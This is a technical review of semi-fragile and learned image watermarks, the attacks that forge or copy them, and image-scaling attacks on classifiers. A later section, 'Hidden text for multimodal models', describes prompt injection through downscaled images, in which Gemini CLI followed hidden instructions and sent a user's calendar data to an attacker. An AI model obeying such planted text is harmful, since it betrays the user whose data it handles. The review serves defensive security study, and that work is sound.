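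They marked 1,000 photographs with each of five systems, trained the program on 70% of the photographs and tested it on the rest. Against Lin and Chang's method, the program was right 73% of the time with one hidden bit per block, 97% with two and 100% with four. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Choosing positions that mimic the statistics of natural pictures lowered the program's accuracy from 100% to 63%, but also reduced image quality.

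Sun and Yang hide four bits per block by a closely related method, so a similar program would probably recognise their marked images too, although nobody seems to have tried. Such a program would help a less informed attacker find out which defence to study, but not an adaptive attacker, who already knows the mark is there.

As of late 2026, there appear to be no published replications of Sun and Yang's experiments or attacks aimed at their scheme. The lack of attacks is weak evidence of security, since a scheme that few people use attracts few attackers. All the attacks in the original tests also came from the scheme's designers and targeted one classifier.

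If the secret bits don't depend on the picture, an attacker may be able to copy a valid mark onto another image. *Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection* (2021) counters this by calculating the mark from the image content and a key, and by using the key to make the blocks depend on one another. The method also hides three copies of every bit, which helps distinguish different kinds of change.

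*DeepForgeSeal* (2025) keeps the secret key and the limit on the bit error rate but does not use the JPEG coefficients. Instead, neural networks hide the message in an abstract description of the picture's content. Because the purpose is to reject deepfakes, the networks are trained to make the message survive harmless processing but break when an edit changes the picture's meaning, such as whose face it shows. A perturbation of a few grey levels does not change the meaning, so this kind of watermark could survive the attacks that Sun and Yang wanted their watermark to detect.

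## Learned watermarks and the copying of valid marks

Sun and Yang chose by hand which JPEG coefficients would carry their secret bits. In a *learned watermark*, a neural network called the encoder learns to hide the message, and a second network, the decoder, reads it back. Developers can include filtering or resizing in the training so that the message survives those changes. But a decoder that can read the message after many kinds of change may also read it after an attacker has copied it into a different picture.

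### Training a mark to break

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022), in *FaceSigns*, trained networks to hide an encrypted 128-bit message in a face photograph of 256 × 256 pixels. The message should survive what people and websites routinely do to photographs, and break if somebody swaps the face. Each training step works like this:

1. The encoder takes a photograph and a message and produces a marked photograph.
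2. The program makes a permitted copy with an ordinary change, such as blurring, JPEG compression at quality 40 to 80, a change of contrast or a rotation of up to 10 degrees.
3. It makes a tampered copy by erasing most of the mark from the eyes, nose and lips.
4. The decoder reads a message from each copy, and the program adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

The part of the loss that concerns the message is:

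L = average bit error on the permitted copy − average bit error on the tampered copy

Suppose the message is 1011 and the decoder outputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for the permitted copy, an average error of 0.125. If it outputs 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 for the tampered copy, which is no better than guessing, the average error is 0.55 and the loss is −0.425. Other parts of the loss keep the marked photograph close to the original, partly by training a third network to tell the two apart.

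The tampered copies simulate a face swap by partly erasing the mark. If a pixel was 120 in the original and 124 after marking, erasing three quarters of the mark leaves 121. Neekhara and colleagues avoided training on real deepfake programs because the mark might then break only for those programs. They tested the trained networks on permitted changes and face swaps not used in training, and report an AUC of 0.996, where guessing would give 0.5.

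This training optimizes the mark to break when the eyes, nose or lips change, but an edit elsewhere, such as a different badge on a jacket, may leave the message readable. The decoder also learns to tolerate large changes in pixel values. Halving the contrast can move a bright pixel by 40 levels, five times the usual perturbation budget of 8, so a perturbation aimed at a classifier could well leave the message intact.

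The decoder is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy of it can attack it in the same way as a classifier. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that makes a decoder report the right message. The attacker could swap a face and then repair the message this way. Encrypting the message doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can reproduce the encrypted bits without knowing what they mean.

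### Naming the change from the damage

A passport photograph should not change at all after the authority issues it, so a fragile mark suits it better. In one known fraud, *morphing*, software blends two faces so that both people can travel on the same passport. In *Fragile Watermarking for Image Certification Using Deep Steganographic Embedding* (2025), Ghiani, Rodriguez Chivata and colleagues hid the logo of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 827 face photographs. Changing a photograph damages the logo that the decoder recovers, and the team trained a classifier to identify the change from that damage.

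The classifier chose between compression, resizing, blurring, sharpening, two kinds of noise and morphing, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The team hid the logos with two different networks:

| Network used for the training photographs | Accuracy with the same network | Accuracy with the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Stegformer | 99.96% | 71.92% |
| SteGuz | 99.95% | 80.51% |

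An authority would normally keep one embedding network, so the lower figures matter mainly if it changes networks or has to check another country's photographs. Many of the mistakes were minor, such as confusing the two kinds of noise.

The accuracy figures measure how well the classifier identifies the type of change, but not how well it detects that a change was made, because it has no category for an untouched photograph. One of the "sharpening" settings has an intensity of 0, which may not alter the photograph. Ghiani and colleagues suggest detecting tampering with a separate rule that flags a photograph if the recovered logo differs too much from the real one, but they give no false rejection rate for it. A digital signature would detect any change to the file without such a threshold, but the damaged logo is useful because it also suggests what happened to the photograph.

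Every photograph carries the same logo, and the method has no secret key. An attacker who obtains the embedding network can morph two faces and then hide the same logo in the morphed image. Ghiani and colleagues leave tests against deliberate attacks to future work.

### Moving a mark to another picture

Often an attacker doesn't need the embedding network, because they can copy the mark from a genuine picture. Suppose a factory camera stores the secret bits 1001 in the last binary digits of four pixels, changing their values from 120, 64, 200 and 33 to 121, 64, 200 and 33. An attacker wants the verifier to accept another picture, with the values 90, 91, 140 and 52. Copying the last binary digits from the genuine picture changes these to 91, 90, 140 and 53, so no pixel changes by more than one level. The verifier reads 1001 and accepts the picture, although the attacker never learned the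 key.

The copy works because the bits don't depend on the picture. The camera could instead use a key to compute the bits from the rest of each value, found by halving the value and rounding down. This gives 60, 32, 100 and 16 for the first picture and 45, 45, 70 and 26 for the second, so the second would normally need different bits. With four bits the copy might still match by chance, but with 128 it practically never would.

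Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel published the *copy attack* in 2000 for marks that the attacker can't read directly. The attacker smooths a marked picture and treats what the smoothing removes as an estimate of the mark. If a marked pixel is 124 and smoothing gives 120, the attacker adds 4 to the same pixel of the target picture. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attacker who has several marked pictures and their originals can get a better estimate by averaging the differences. Averaging cancels out errors that vary from picture to picture but preserves a mark that is the same in all of them.

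Making the mark depend on the content isn't enough if the verifier checks each block of the picture separately, as Holliman and Memon showed in 2000 with a block-substitution attack. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 pictures that one camera marked with the same key, each with 784 blocks. For each position in the forged picture, the attacker picks whichever of the 1,000 genuine blocks from that position looks most like the target. Every block in the forged picture then carries a valid mark, so the verifier accepts the picture.

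Sun and Yang's scheme would also accept such a collage if the camera reused its secret bits, which is another reason to use new bits for every picture.

### Forging from a single picture

A copy attack needs a good estimate of the mark, and smoothing gives a poor one. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method of estimating it that still needs only one marked image, without a copy of the watermarking networks or any queries to them. For the mark to survive compression and noise, the encoder has to make it stronger or spread it more widely. This leaves patterns that an ordinary image-recognition network responds to, even when people can't see them.

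Their program feeds the marked picture through such a network and sorts the network's internal channels into groups. It assumes the two smallest groups respond to the mark, then calculates a perturbation that disrupts those channels as much as possible. This perturbation is roughly the mark with its sign reversed, so subtracting it from a clean picture adds the mark. For some schemes, a further step also copies other features of the marked picture.

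The table compares this attack with the copy attack from 2000 on five learned watermarks:

| Watermark | Copy attack succeeded | New attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIMoG | 13% | 100% |
| HiDDeN | 16% | 91% |
| StegaStamp | 9% | 100% |
| RivaGAN | 6% | 18% |
| CIN | 10% | 100% |

These results assume a very lenient verifier. Ba and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if at least 57% to 62.5% of its bits were correct, depending on the scheme. Random guessing would get 50% right. They set these thresholds so that an unmarked picture would rarely pass by chance, which makes sense for an owner trying to recognise a damaged copy. A verifier like Sun and Yang's, which allows only 1% of the bits to be wrong, would probably reject many of these forgeries.

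Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, measured how many bits a forger gets right. They estimated the mark from one picture by filtering it and added the estimate to a clean picture. They did this for networks with and without training on noisy and distorted pictures:

| Watermark | Test pictures | Correct bits, ordinary training | Correct bits, robust training |
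|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Everyday scenes | 67.93% | 95.44% |
| StegaStamp | Faces | 83.32% | 100% |
| HiDDeN | Everyday scenes | 53.3% | 62.93% |
| HiDDeN | Faces | 55.15% | 68.93% |

Robust training made forgery easier in all four cases. The encoder learns to hide a stronger mark, and the decoder learns to read damaged ones, including a forger's rough copy. HiDDeN looks safer partly because its ordinary decoder recovered only 83% to 89% of the bits even from genuine marked pictures.

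The same work describes how an attacker can recover a user's secret message from one picture carrying the user's mark, with access to a service that marks pictures on request. The attacker asks the service to mark a clean picture twice, with messages that differ in one bit, and keeps the bit value that gives a mark more like the user's. Repeating this for each bit of a 100-bit message takes at most about 200 requests. Against robust StegaStamp, the attack recovered 97% of the bits for everyday scenes and 98% for faces.

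Zhang and colleagues add a training term that discourages the encoder from leaving the message in the difference between the marked picture and the original. This lowered the recovered share to 83% and 78%, but it did much less against forgery. With 30 marked pictures per user, a forger still got about 95% of the bits right on robust StegaStamp, compared with 99% to 100% before. A verifier that allows 1% of the bits to be wrong would reject a picture with 5% wrong. But Sun and Yang's own marked pictures had 3.8% wrong after five recompressions, so a verifier that accepts heavily recompressed pictures would come close to accepting forgeries too.

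### Tying the mark to the picture

The mark should therefore depend on the picture, but a mark that depends on exact pixel values breaks when somebody recompresses the file. Zhou and colleagues make it depend on a caption of the picture instead. A program writes the caption, and the owner signs it with a private key. The system turns the caption and signature into a QR code of 53 × 53 squares and hides it in a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. The verifier recovers the code and checks the signature with the public key.

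A signature fails if even one bit is wrong, so the decoder has to recover the code exactly. MetaSeal uses an *invertible network*, which can run backwards to undo its own calculation, and a QR code can correct some errors by itself. MetaSeal recovered every square of the code from unaltered pictures in two collections. Hiding the code typically changed the values in a picture by about five levels. Zhou and colleagues also report that tampering leaves visible damage in the recovered code.

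The signature shows that the owner signed the caption. If an attacker moves the whole code to another picture, the signature remains valid, so the verifier must also caption the received picture and compare the two captions. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a supplementary check, but it is the only part of the scheme that ties the signature to the picture's content. Captions are also coarse, so a sound casting and a cracked one might both be described as "a metal part on a table".

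*TetherMark* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is meant to close this gap. In its example, a seller registers a photograph of a particular wristwatch on an online marketplace, and an attacker copies the mark to a photograph of another watch, which would get the same caption. TetherMark accepts a picture only if it carries the right message and shows the registered watch.

When the owner registers a picture, a secret key determines pairs of patches inside the object. A network measures how the marked picture differs from the original in each patch, and a private record stores how the two measurements in each pair compare. The verifier later finds the same patches in the received picture, even if the object has moved, and repeats the measurements.

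The test used 240 objects and ten kinds of permitted edit, from compression to repainting the object in a different material. TetherMark accepted 92.08% of the 2,400 edited pictures, so it falsely rejected about one in 13. It accepted 9.17% of pictures with marks copied by one attack and 16.25% of those with marks copied by another. The watermarks that Wei and colleagues compared it with accepted between 78% and 100% of such pictures.

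These are large improvements, but TetherMark needs a private record of about 600 kilobytes per picture, which includes the original image of the object. A factory that could deliver this record safely wouldn't need to check the received picture, because the classifier could use the stored image instead. TetherMark also permits edits that are far too broad for inspection, such as a new material or a redrawn surface, which could hide the crack.

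### Which attacks the tests covered

No one appears to have tested any of these systems against a perturbation calculated to make a separate classifier mislabel the image. FaceSigns was tested on face swaps meant to deceive people, and the passport study used ordinary image processing and morphs. A morph can also deceive face recognition software, but by visibly blending two people rather than exploiting a particular network.

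The tests of MetaSeal and of the defence by Zhang and colleagues measure whether the mark survives and whether an attacker can forge it. Wei and colleagues used a calculated perturbation of up to 4 levels, but aimed it at a program that decides whether two pictures show the same object. After 1,000 steps, that program and its watermark check together accepted 56.67% of the forgeries, while TetherMark accepted 5 of 60. The attack was not tailored to TetherMark, so this is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker. Sun and Yang's tests with ResNet50V2 are more relevant to protecting a classifier, despite their gaps.

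### Learning from the verifier's answers

An attacker without the key or the decoder may still be able to submit pictures and see which ones the verifier accepts. In the service that Zhang and colleagues describe, a user submits a marked picture with a message and learns whether the two match. If the service tolerates 10 mismatches, an attacker who can also use this check and has already recovered 97 of a victim's 100 bits would get a match even with the other three bits wrong.

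The attacker submits the victim's picture with the 97% correct message, which passes. The rest works like the query attack on Sun and Yang's mark, except that the attacker changes the message instead of the picture. They flip bits until one more mismatch would cause a rejection, then test each bit in turn. About 100 more queries reveal every bit the decoder reads from the picture. If the service reported the number of mismatches, the attacker could start from a random guess and still need only about 100 queries.

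Queries can also help an attacker who doesn't know how the mark works. They can blend a genuine marked picture with the picture they want accepted:

z = λx + (1 − λ)y

Here x is the marked picture, y is the forgery, and λ is the share of x, from 0 to 1. If raising λ never turns an acceptance into a rejection, the attacker can find the smallest λ that the verifier accepts to within about a thousandth using ten queries, each of which halves the remaining range. The attacker can then make small changes that bring z closer to y and keep the ones that the verifier accepts.

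Both methods work because the verifier tolerates some errors, which lets the attacker approach the limit gradually. They fail against a digital signature because the signature check rejects every altered file in the same way. An operator with a tolerant verifier can hide the error count, limit how often anyone can submit similar pictures, and use a new secret for each picture. None of this is possible if the verifier is public, because an attacker can run it on their own computer as often as they like.

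### A watermark that anyone can check

A public verifier would let a newspaper or an insurer check a mark without sharing a secret with the camera. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) prove one such scheme unforgeable in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. The camera halves every colour value, rounds down and signs the result with its private key. It then hides the signature in the last binary digits of the original values, which the halving and rounding remove. The verifier repeats the halving and rounding, reads the signature from the last digits and checks it with the public key.

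For the pixel values 120, 64, 200 and 33, the camera halves each value, rounds down, and signs the results: 60, 32, 100 and 16. Hiding the signature in the image can change 120 to 121, but 121 also gives 60. If an attacker raises the pixel to 128, the result becomes 64 and the check fails. To forge a mark, the attacker has to forge the signature or find a different picture with the same halved values. Any such picture differs by at most one level per value, so Fairoze and colleagues argue that it looks the same.

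Changing pixel values by one level can still affect a classifier's output. A standard signature has 512 bits, while a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 last digits, so the signature leaves most of them unused. The verifier should require the unused digits to have a fixed value, such as 0. Otherwise, an attacker could set them freely, which amounts to an adversarial perturbation with a budget of one level.

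Unlike a C2PA signature, this one survives when a website deletes the metadata. But recompression changes the halved values, so the mark has no useful robustness. Fairoze and colleagues therefore describe a stronger version that signs an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise what a picture looks like. The embedding should stay nearly the same after permitted changes. The camera hides the embedding e and its signature σ in the picture with a robust watermark, and the verifier accepts a received picture x′ if:

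Verify_pk(e, σ) = accept and Embed(x′) is close to e.

They prove that this version is also unforgeable if nobody can forge the signature or make two unrelated pictures *collide*, meaning that their embeddings match. The second condition fails in practice, so the copy attack still works with one extra calculation. The attacker reads e and σ from a genuine photograph, perturbs a forgery until its embedding is close to e, and hides the same e and σ in it.

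To see how hard the calculation is, they tested several embedding networks on pairs of pictures, some of them two versions of one photograph and others unrelated. The best version of a network called SSCD separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.986. A 20-step attack that changed each value by at most 4 levels reduced the AUC to 0.057, which means the network nearly always rated unrelated pictures as more alike than two versions of the same photograph. The networks that worked best on unaltered pictures tended to resist the attack slightly better, but the attack could break all of them.

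Limited capacity is a smaller obstacle. Fairoze and colleagues cited a robust watermark that holds at most 200 bits, too few for a 512-bit signature, but they expected capacity to grow. MetaSeal's hidden code has 2,809 squares and holds both the signature and a caption. MetaSeal uses the caption in place of an embedding, and unrelated pictures can have the same caption even if no attacker has altered them.

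Fairoze and colleagues hope that embeddings will become harder to attack as they come closer to human vision. That would help against a swapped picture, but a perturbation too small for people to see could still go undetected, as it could with DeepForgeSeal.

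## When the checked image is resized before classification

A signature or watermark check covers the received image, x, but the classifier often labels a smaller version, s(x). Many networks take images of one fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so a library function, s, shrinks larger images to fit. An attacker who can make s(x) show something different from x can therefore get a wrong label for an image that looks right and passes the check.

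Resizing happens even when the operator chooses the camera. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) notes that NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took images of 200 × 66 pixels, while the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced images between 320 × 240 and 1928 × 1208 pixels.

### One pixel in sixteen

The simplest way to shrink a picture is *nearest-neighbour sampling*, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. To reduce 800 × 800 pixels to 200 × 200, it keeps every fourth pixel in every fourth row, or one pixel in 16. An attacker can copy a different 200 × 200 picture into those positions and leave the other pixels unchanged. The classifier then receives exactly the attacker's picture.

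Suppose all 16 pixels in a 4 × 4 cell are 120. The program keeps only one of them, and the attacker changes that one to 30. The small picture then has 30 at that point, but the cell's average in the full-size picture falls only to about 114, so a person sees a slightly darker grey, perhaps with a faint dot. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) calls the discarded pixels "camouflaging regions" because they can show anything without affecting the result.

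Other methods combine several neighbouring pixels, giving the most weight to those near the centre. If a method combines σ pixels in each direction and shrinks the picture by a factor of β, the share of pixels it reads is at most:

r ≤ σ² / β²

For nearest-neighbour sampling, σ is 1, so shrinking each side of the image by a factor of 4 means that only 1 pixel in 16 affects the resized image. The attacker can lower this share by sending a larger image. At 1600 × 1600 pixels, only 1 pixel in 64 would affect the result.

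### A wolf inside a sheep

Xiao and colleagues automated the attack for methods that mix pixels. Given an original x and a target picture t, their program looks for the smallest change δ that produces the target after resizing:

minimise ‖δ‖² so that every pixel of s(x + δ) is within τ of t

In the tests, τ was 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 grey levels. Resizing is a weighted sum of pixels, so finding the altered image is a standard optimisation problem that doesn't involve the classifier. In one example, a 672 × 224 picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when resized to 224 × 224.

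The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, which online services keep hidden. The team made probe images to find them, each containing four smaller images that would appear only under particular resizing settings. Testing 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods took 150 probes and up to several minutes.

They then hid a sheep in 935 photographs containing no sheep or similar animals and sent them to four commercial services. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every photograph as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% as sheep with confidence above 0.9. When the team reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

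As with a swapped photograph, adversarial training doesn't help, because the small picture really does show a sheep.

### Scaling methods that read every pixel

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to this sparse reading of pixels and derived the limit on r given above. They also found that the name of a method doesn't determine how many pixels it reads. The table gives σ for the library versions they examined:

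| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow | Largest share read by OpenCV and TensorFlow at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β | 1/4 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β | All |
| Area | β | β | All |

Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the picture gets larger, so those methods never skip pixels. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each cell with equal weight, so in the example above it would give 114 instead of 30. To bring the average down to 30, the attacker would have to turn 12 of the 16 pixels black.

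The team tested these methods with 600 pairs of photographs and asked 36 people what they saw in the full-size pictures. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attacks went unnoticed when scaling shrank the pictures by more than a factor of 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, people always noticed the hidden picture. An attack adapted to Pillow limited how much most pixels could change, but it worked on none of 120 pairs with bilinear scaling and one of 120 with bicubic.

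Two attacks designed for area scaling produced the attacker's label every time, but they largely overwrote the original picture. Pixels typically changed by about 95 grey levels in one attack and 118 in the other. Choosing an original that already resembled the target reduced these changes to about 40 and 64, but the target was still visible.

Area scaling therefore stops an attacker from hiding a second picture inside the first, but the attacker can still replace the first picture openly. Area scaling is enough when a person looks at the full-size picture or a signature protects it, but it doesn't help when the feed is unsigned and nobody watches it.

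An operator who has to keep a vulnerable resizing method can repair the picture before resizing it. The team's *selective median filter* replaces each pixel that the resizer will read with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the resizer will also read. In the example, the filter changes the 30 back to 120. It restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and changed the label of about 1% of untouched ones. An attacker who knew about the filter had to alter around 40% of the pixels in each window to defeat it, and altering even 20% left clear traces.

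Quiring and colleagues claim that their defence prevents every variant of the attack. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) challenges this by exploiting the weakness in resizing together with ordinary adversarial perturbations, and describes two techniques for getting around the filters. An attacker who only needs a wrong label doesn't have to hide a whole second picture in the image, so tests that use complete hidden pictures may overstate how well the filters protect a classifier.

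### Hidden text for multimodal models

Attackers can also use resizing to pass hidden instructions to models that handle both images and text. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model treats them as commands. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images in which such text becomes readable only after the system shrinks them. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI service.

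In the most serious case, a user gave an innocent-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool. The model followed instructions hidden in the picture and sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's e-mail address. Google's Vertex AI Studio made the deception easier because it showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model a smaller version.

The calendar theft also required a setting that let the model use outside tools without the user's approval. According to a second-hand summary by AllMind AI, Google responded that this was not a vulnerability in the default configuration, because the user had to turn off a safeguard. Trail of Bits says it used the outside tool's default configuration, which approved the actions automatically. The disagreement concerns what the model may do after reading the text and doesn't affect the finding that the model received a different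 picture from the one the user saw.

Trail of Bits gives no success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) claims success in 87% to 91% of attempts. Its method adjusts the image after each answer from the model and needs about 12 to 16 queries.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, hide text in a way that doesn't depend on sparse reading. An image generator forms the letters from light and dark areas in a busy texture, such as leaves or woven cloth. Each letter covers many pixels, so averaging them preserves it. An attack counted as successful if a model failed to report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it after the picture shrank. The table gives the average for four commercial models:

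| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

In a separate test at the smallest size, area scaling lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%, and a simple median filter did no better. The attack is a much smaller threat at 224 × 224, the size many classifiers use. When the team put the pictures on web pages, two AI agents took actions relevant to the attack in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for ordinary generated pictures.

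### Who hid the second picture

A signature stops a scaling attack made in the channel. If the camera signs the 800 × 800 file and an attacker then changes even one of the 40,000 pixels that determine the resized image, the digest no longer matches and the verifier rejects the file.

A signature check does not detect this attack if the attacker creates the file before it is signed. Suppose an insurance customer hides a picture of a wrecked car in a photograph of an undamaged one, then exports it from an editing program that adds a valid signature. The verifier accepts the file because it has not changed since signing, but the signature does not show what the image will look like after resizing. An employee who opens the file sees an undamaged car, while the classifier receives the resized image, which shows the wreck.

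A semi-fragile watermark has the same limitation if the source marks a picture that already has another picture hidden in it. It is less clear whether the watermark would detect sparse edits made after marking. Sun and Yang tested their watermark on perturbations aimed at a classifier, and neither Xiao and colleagues nor Quiring and colleagues tested scaling attacks on watermarked pictures.

A rough calculation suggests that Sun and Yang's mark would catch a simple version of the attack. In the 800 × 800 example, the resizer reads four of the 64 pixels in each JPEG block. Changing each of the four by 90 levels typically moves a coefficient by about 22 units. Most of the coefficients that can carry the mark have steps of 10 to 19 units, so the attack would flip far more than the 1% of bits that the verifier allows.

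An attacker who knows about the watermark could offset the change using the other 60 pixels in the block, which don't affect the small picture. For example, lowering one pixel by 90 and raising the other 15 in its cell by 6 each keeps the cell's average the same. With 60 pixels to adjust, the attacker could often keep all 16 low-frequency coefficients almost unchanged, so the verifier would find few errors. Sun and Yang's verifier rounds the picture coarsely before classification, which would remove some of the hidden detail. A verifier that sent the original pixels to the classifier would not remove any of it.

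The attacker may also need to change only part of the image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes attacks that alter the whole image from those that alter a small area. A watermark check that counts errors over the whole image could miss a small hidden patch for the same reason it misses a small visible one.

### Checking what the classifier reads

The most direct remedy is to check the exact pixels given to the classifier. A factory camera could shrink each picture to 224 × 224 pixels and sign the result, leaving no resizing step after the check. But the camera then has to match the classifier. If the operator installs a new classifier that takes 299 × 299 pixels, every camera needs an update. If people also need the full-size picture to inspect a fault, the camera can sign both versions together.

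Showing the small picture to a person stops an author who made it deceptive, while signing it doesn't. The insurance employee would see the wrecked car if the screen displayed the classifier's input. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of preview for any system that transforms a user's picture, including command-line tools.

The operator can also fix the preprocessing to one library version, method and output size, and sign the code and settings so that nobody can replace them undetected. Specifying "bilinear" isn't enough, because when each side of an image is shrunk by a factor of 4, OpenCV reads at most a quarter of the pixels and Pillow reads all of them. Fixing the preprocessing also lets an auditor reproduce the resized image from the signed file.

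However, a fixed resizing method can still be vulnerable. Authenticating nearest-neighbour sampling would help the attacker, who needs to know the method in advance. A zero-knowledge proof of correct resizing would not prevent the attack either, because resizing the author's file correctly produces the hidden picture.

Fixed preprocessing should therefore use area scaling or another method that gives every pixel meaningful weight. This takes longer than nearest-neighbour sampling, but Quiring and colleagues found that area scaling and their filters were almost ten times faster than running the VGG19 classifier once. Averaging can blur fine detail, so an operator looking for hairline cracks would need to test whether the classifier still finds them.

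Some researchers prefer to detect the attack and reject the picture. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that the repair filters degrade image quality and are hard to combine with existing scaling methods. Xiao and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of grey levels before and after resizing. In their sheep example, the similarity score was 0.96 for the original picture and 0.50 for the attacked one, but they didn't test an attacker who kept the two distributions alike. Quiring and colleagues point out that a system using detection also has to handle the pictures it rejects.

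Detection is more useful against text that averaging doesn't remove. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, checks a picture for text at full size and in nine smaller versions, then rejects it if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. On 70 attacked pictures, ScaleGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After one round of adapting the attack to the detector, the attack succeeded on 42.5% of 40 new pictures without ScaleGuard and 15% with it.

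The method rejected none of the 70 matching clean pictures in the first test, but with so few pictures, the actual false rejection rate could still be about 4%. It also needs ten readings of every picture, and because it looks for text, it wouldn't detect a hidden object such as a sheep.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by shrinking pictures less. Trail of Bits advises limiting the size of uploads instead of resizing them, and Xiao and colleagues suggest rejecting any picture that isn't already the classifier's input size. Rejecting pictures works for a factory that controls its cameras, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it is impractical for a website whose users upload pictures of many sizes.
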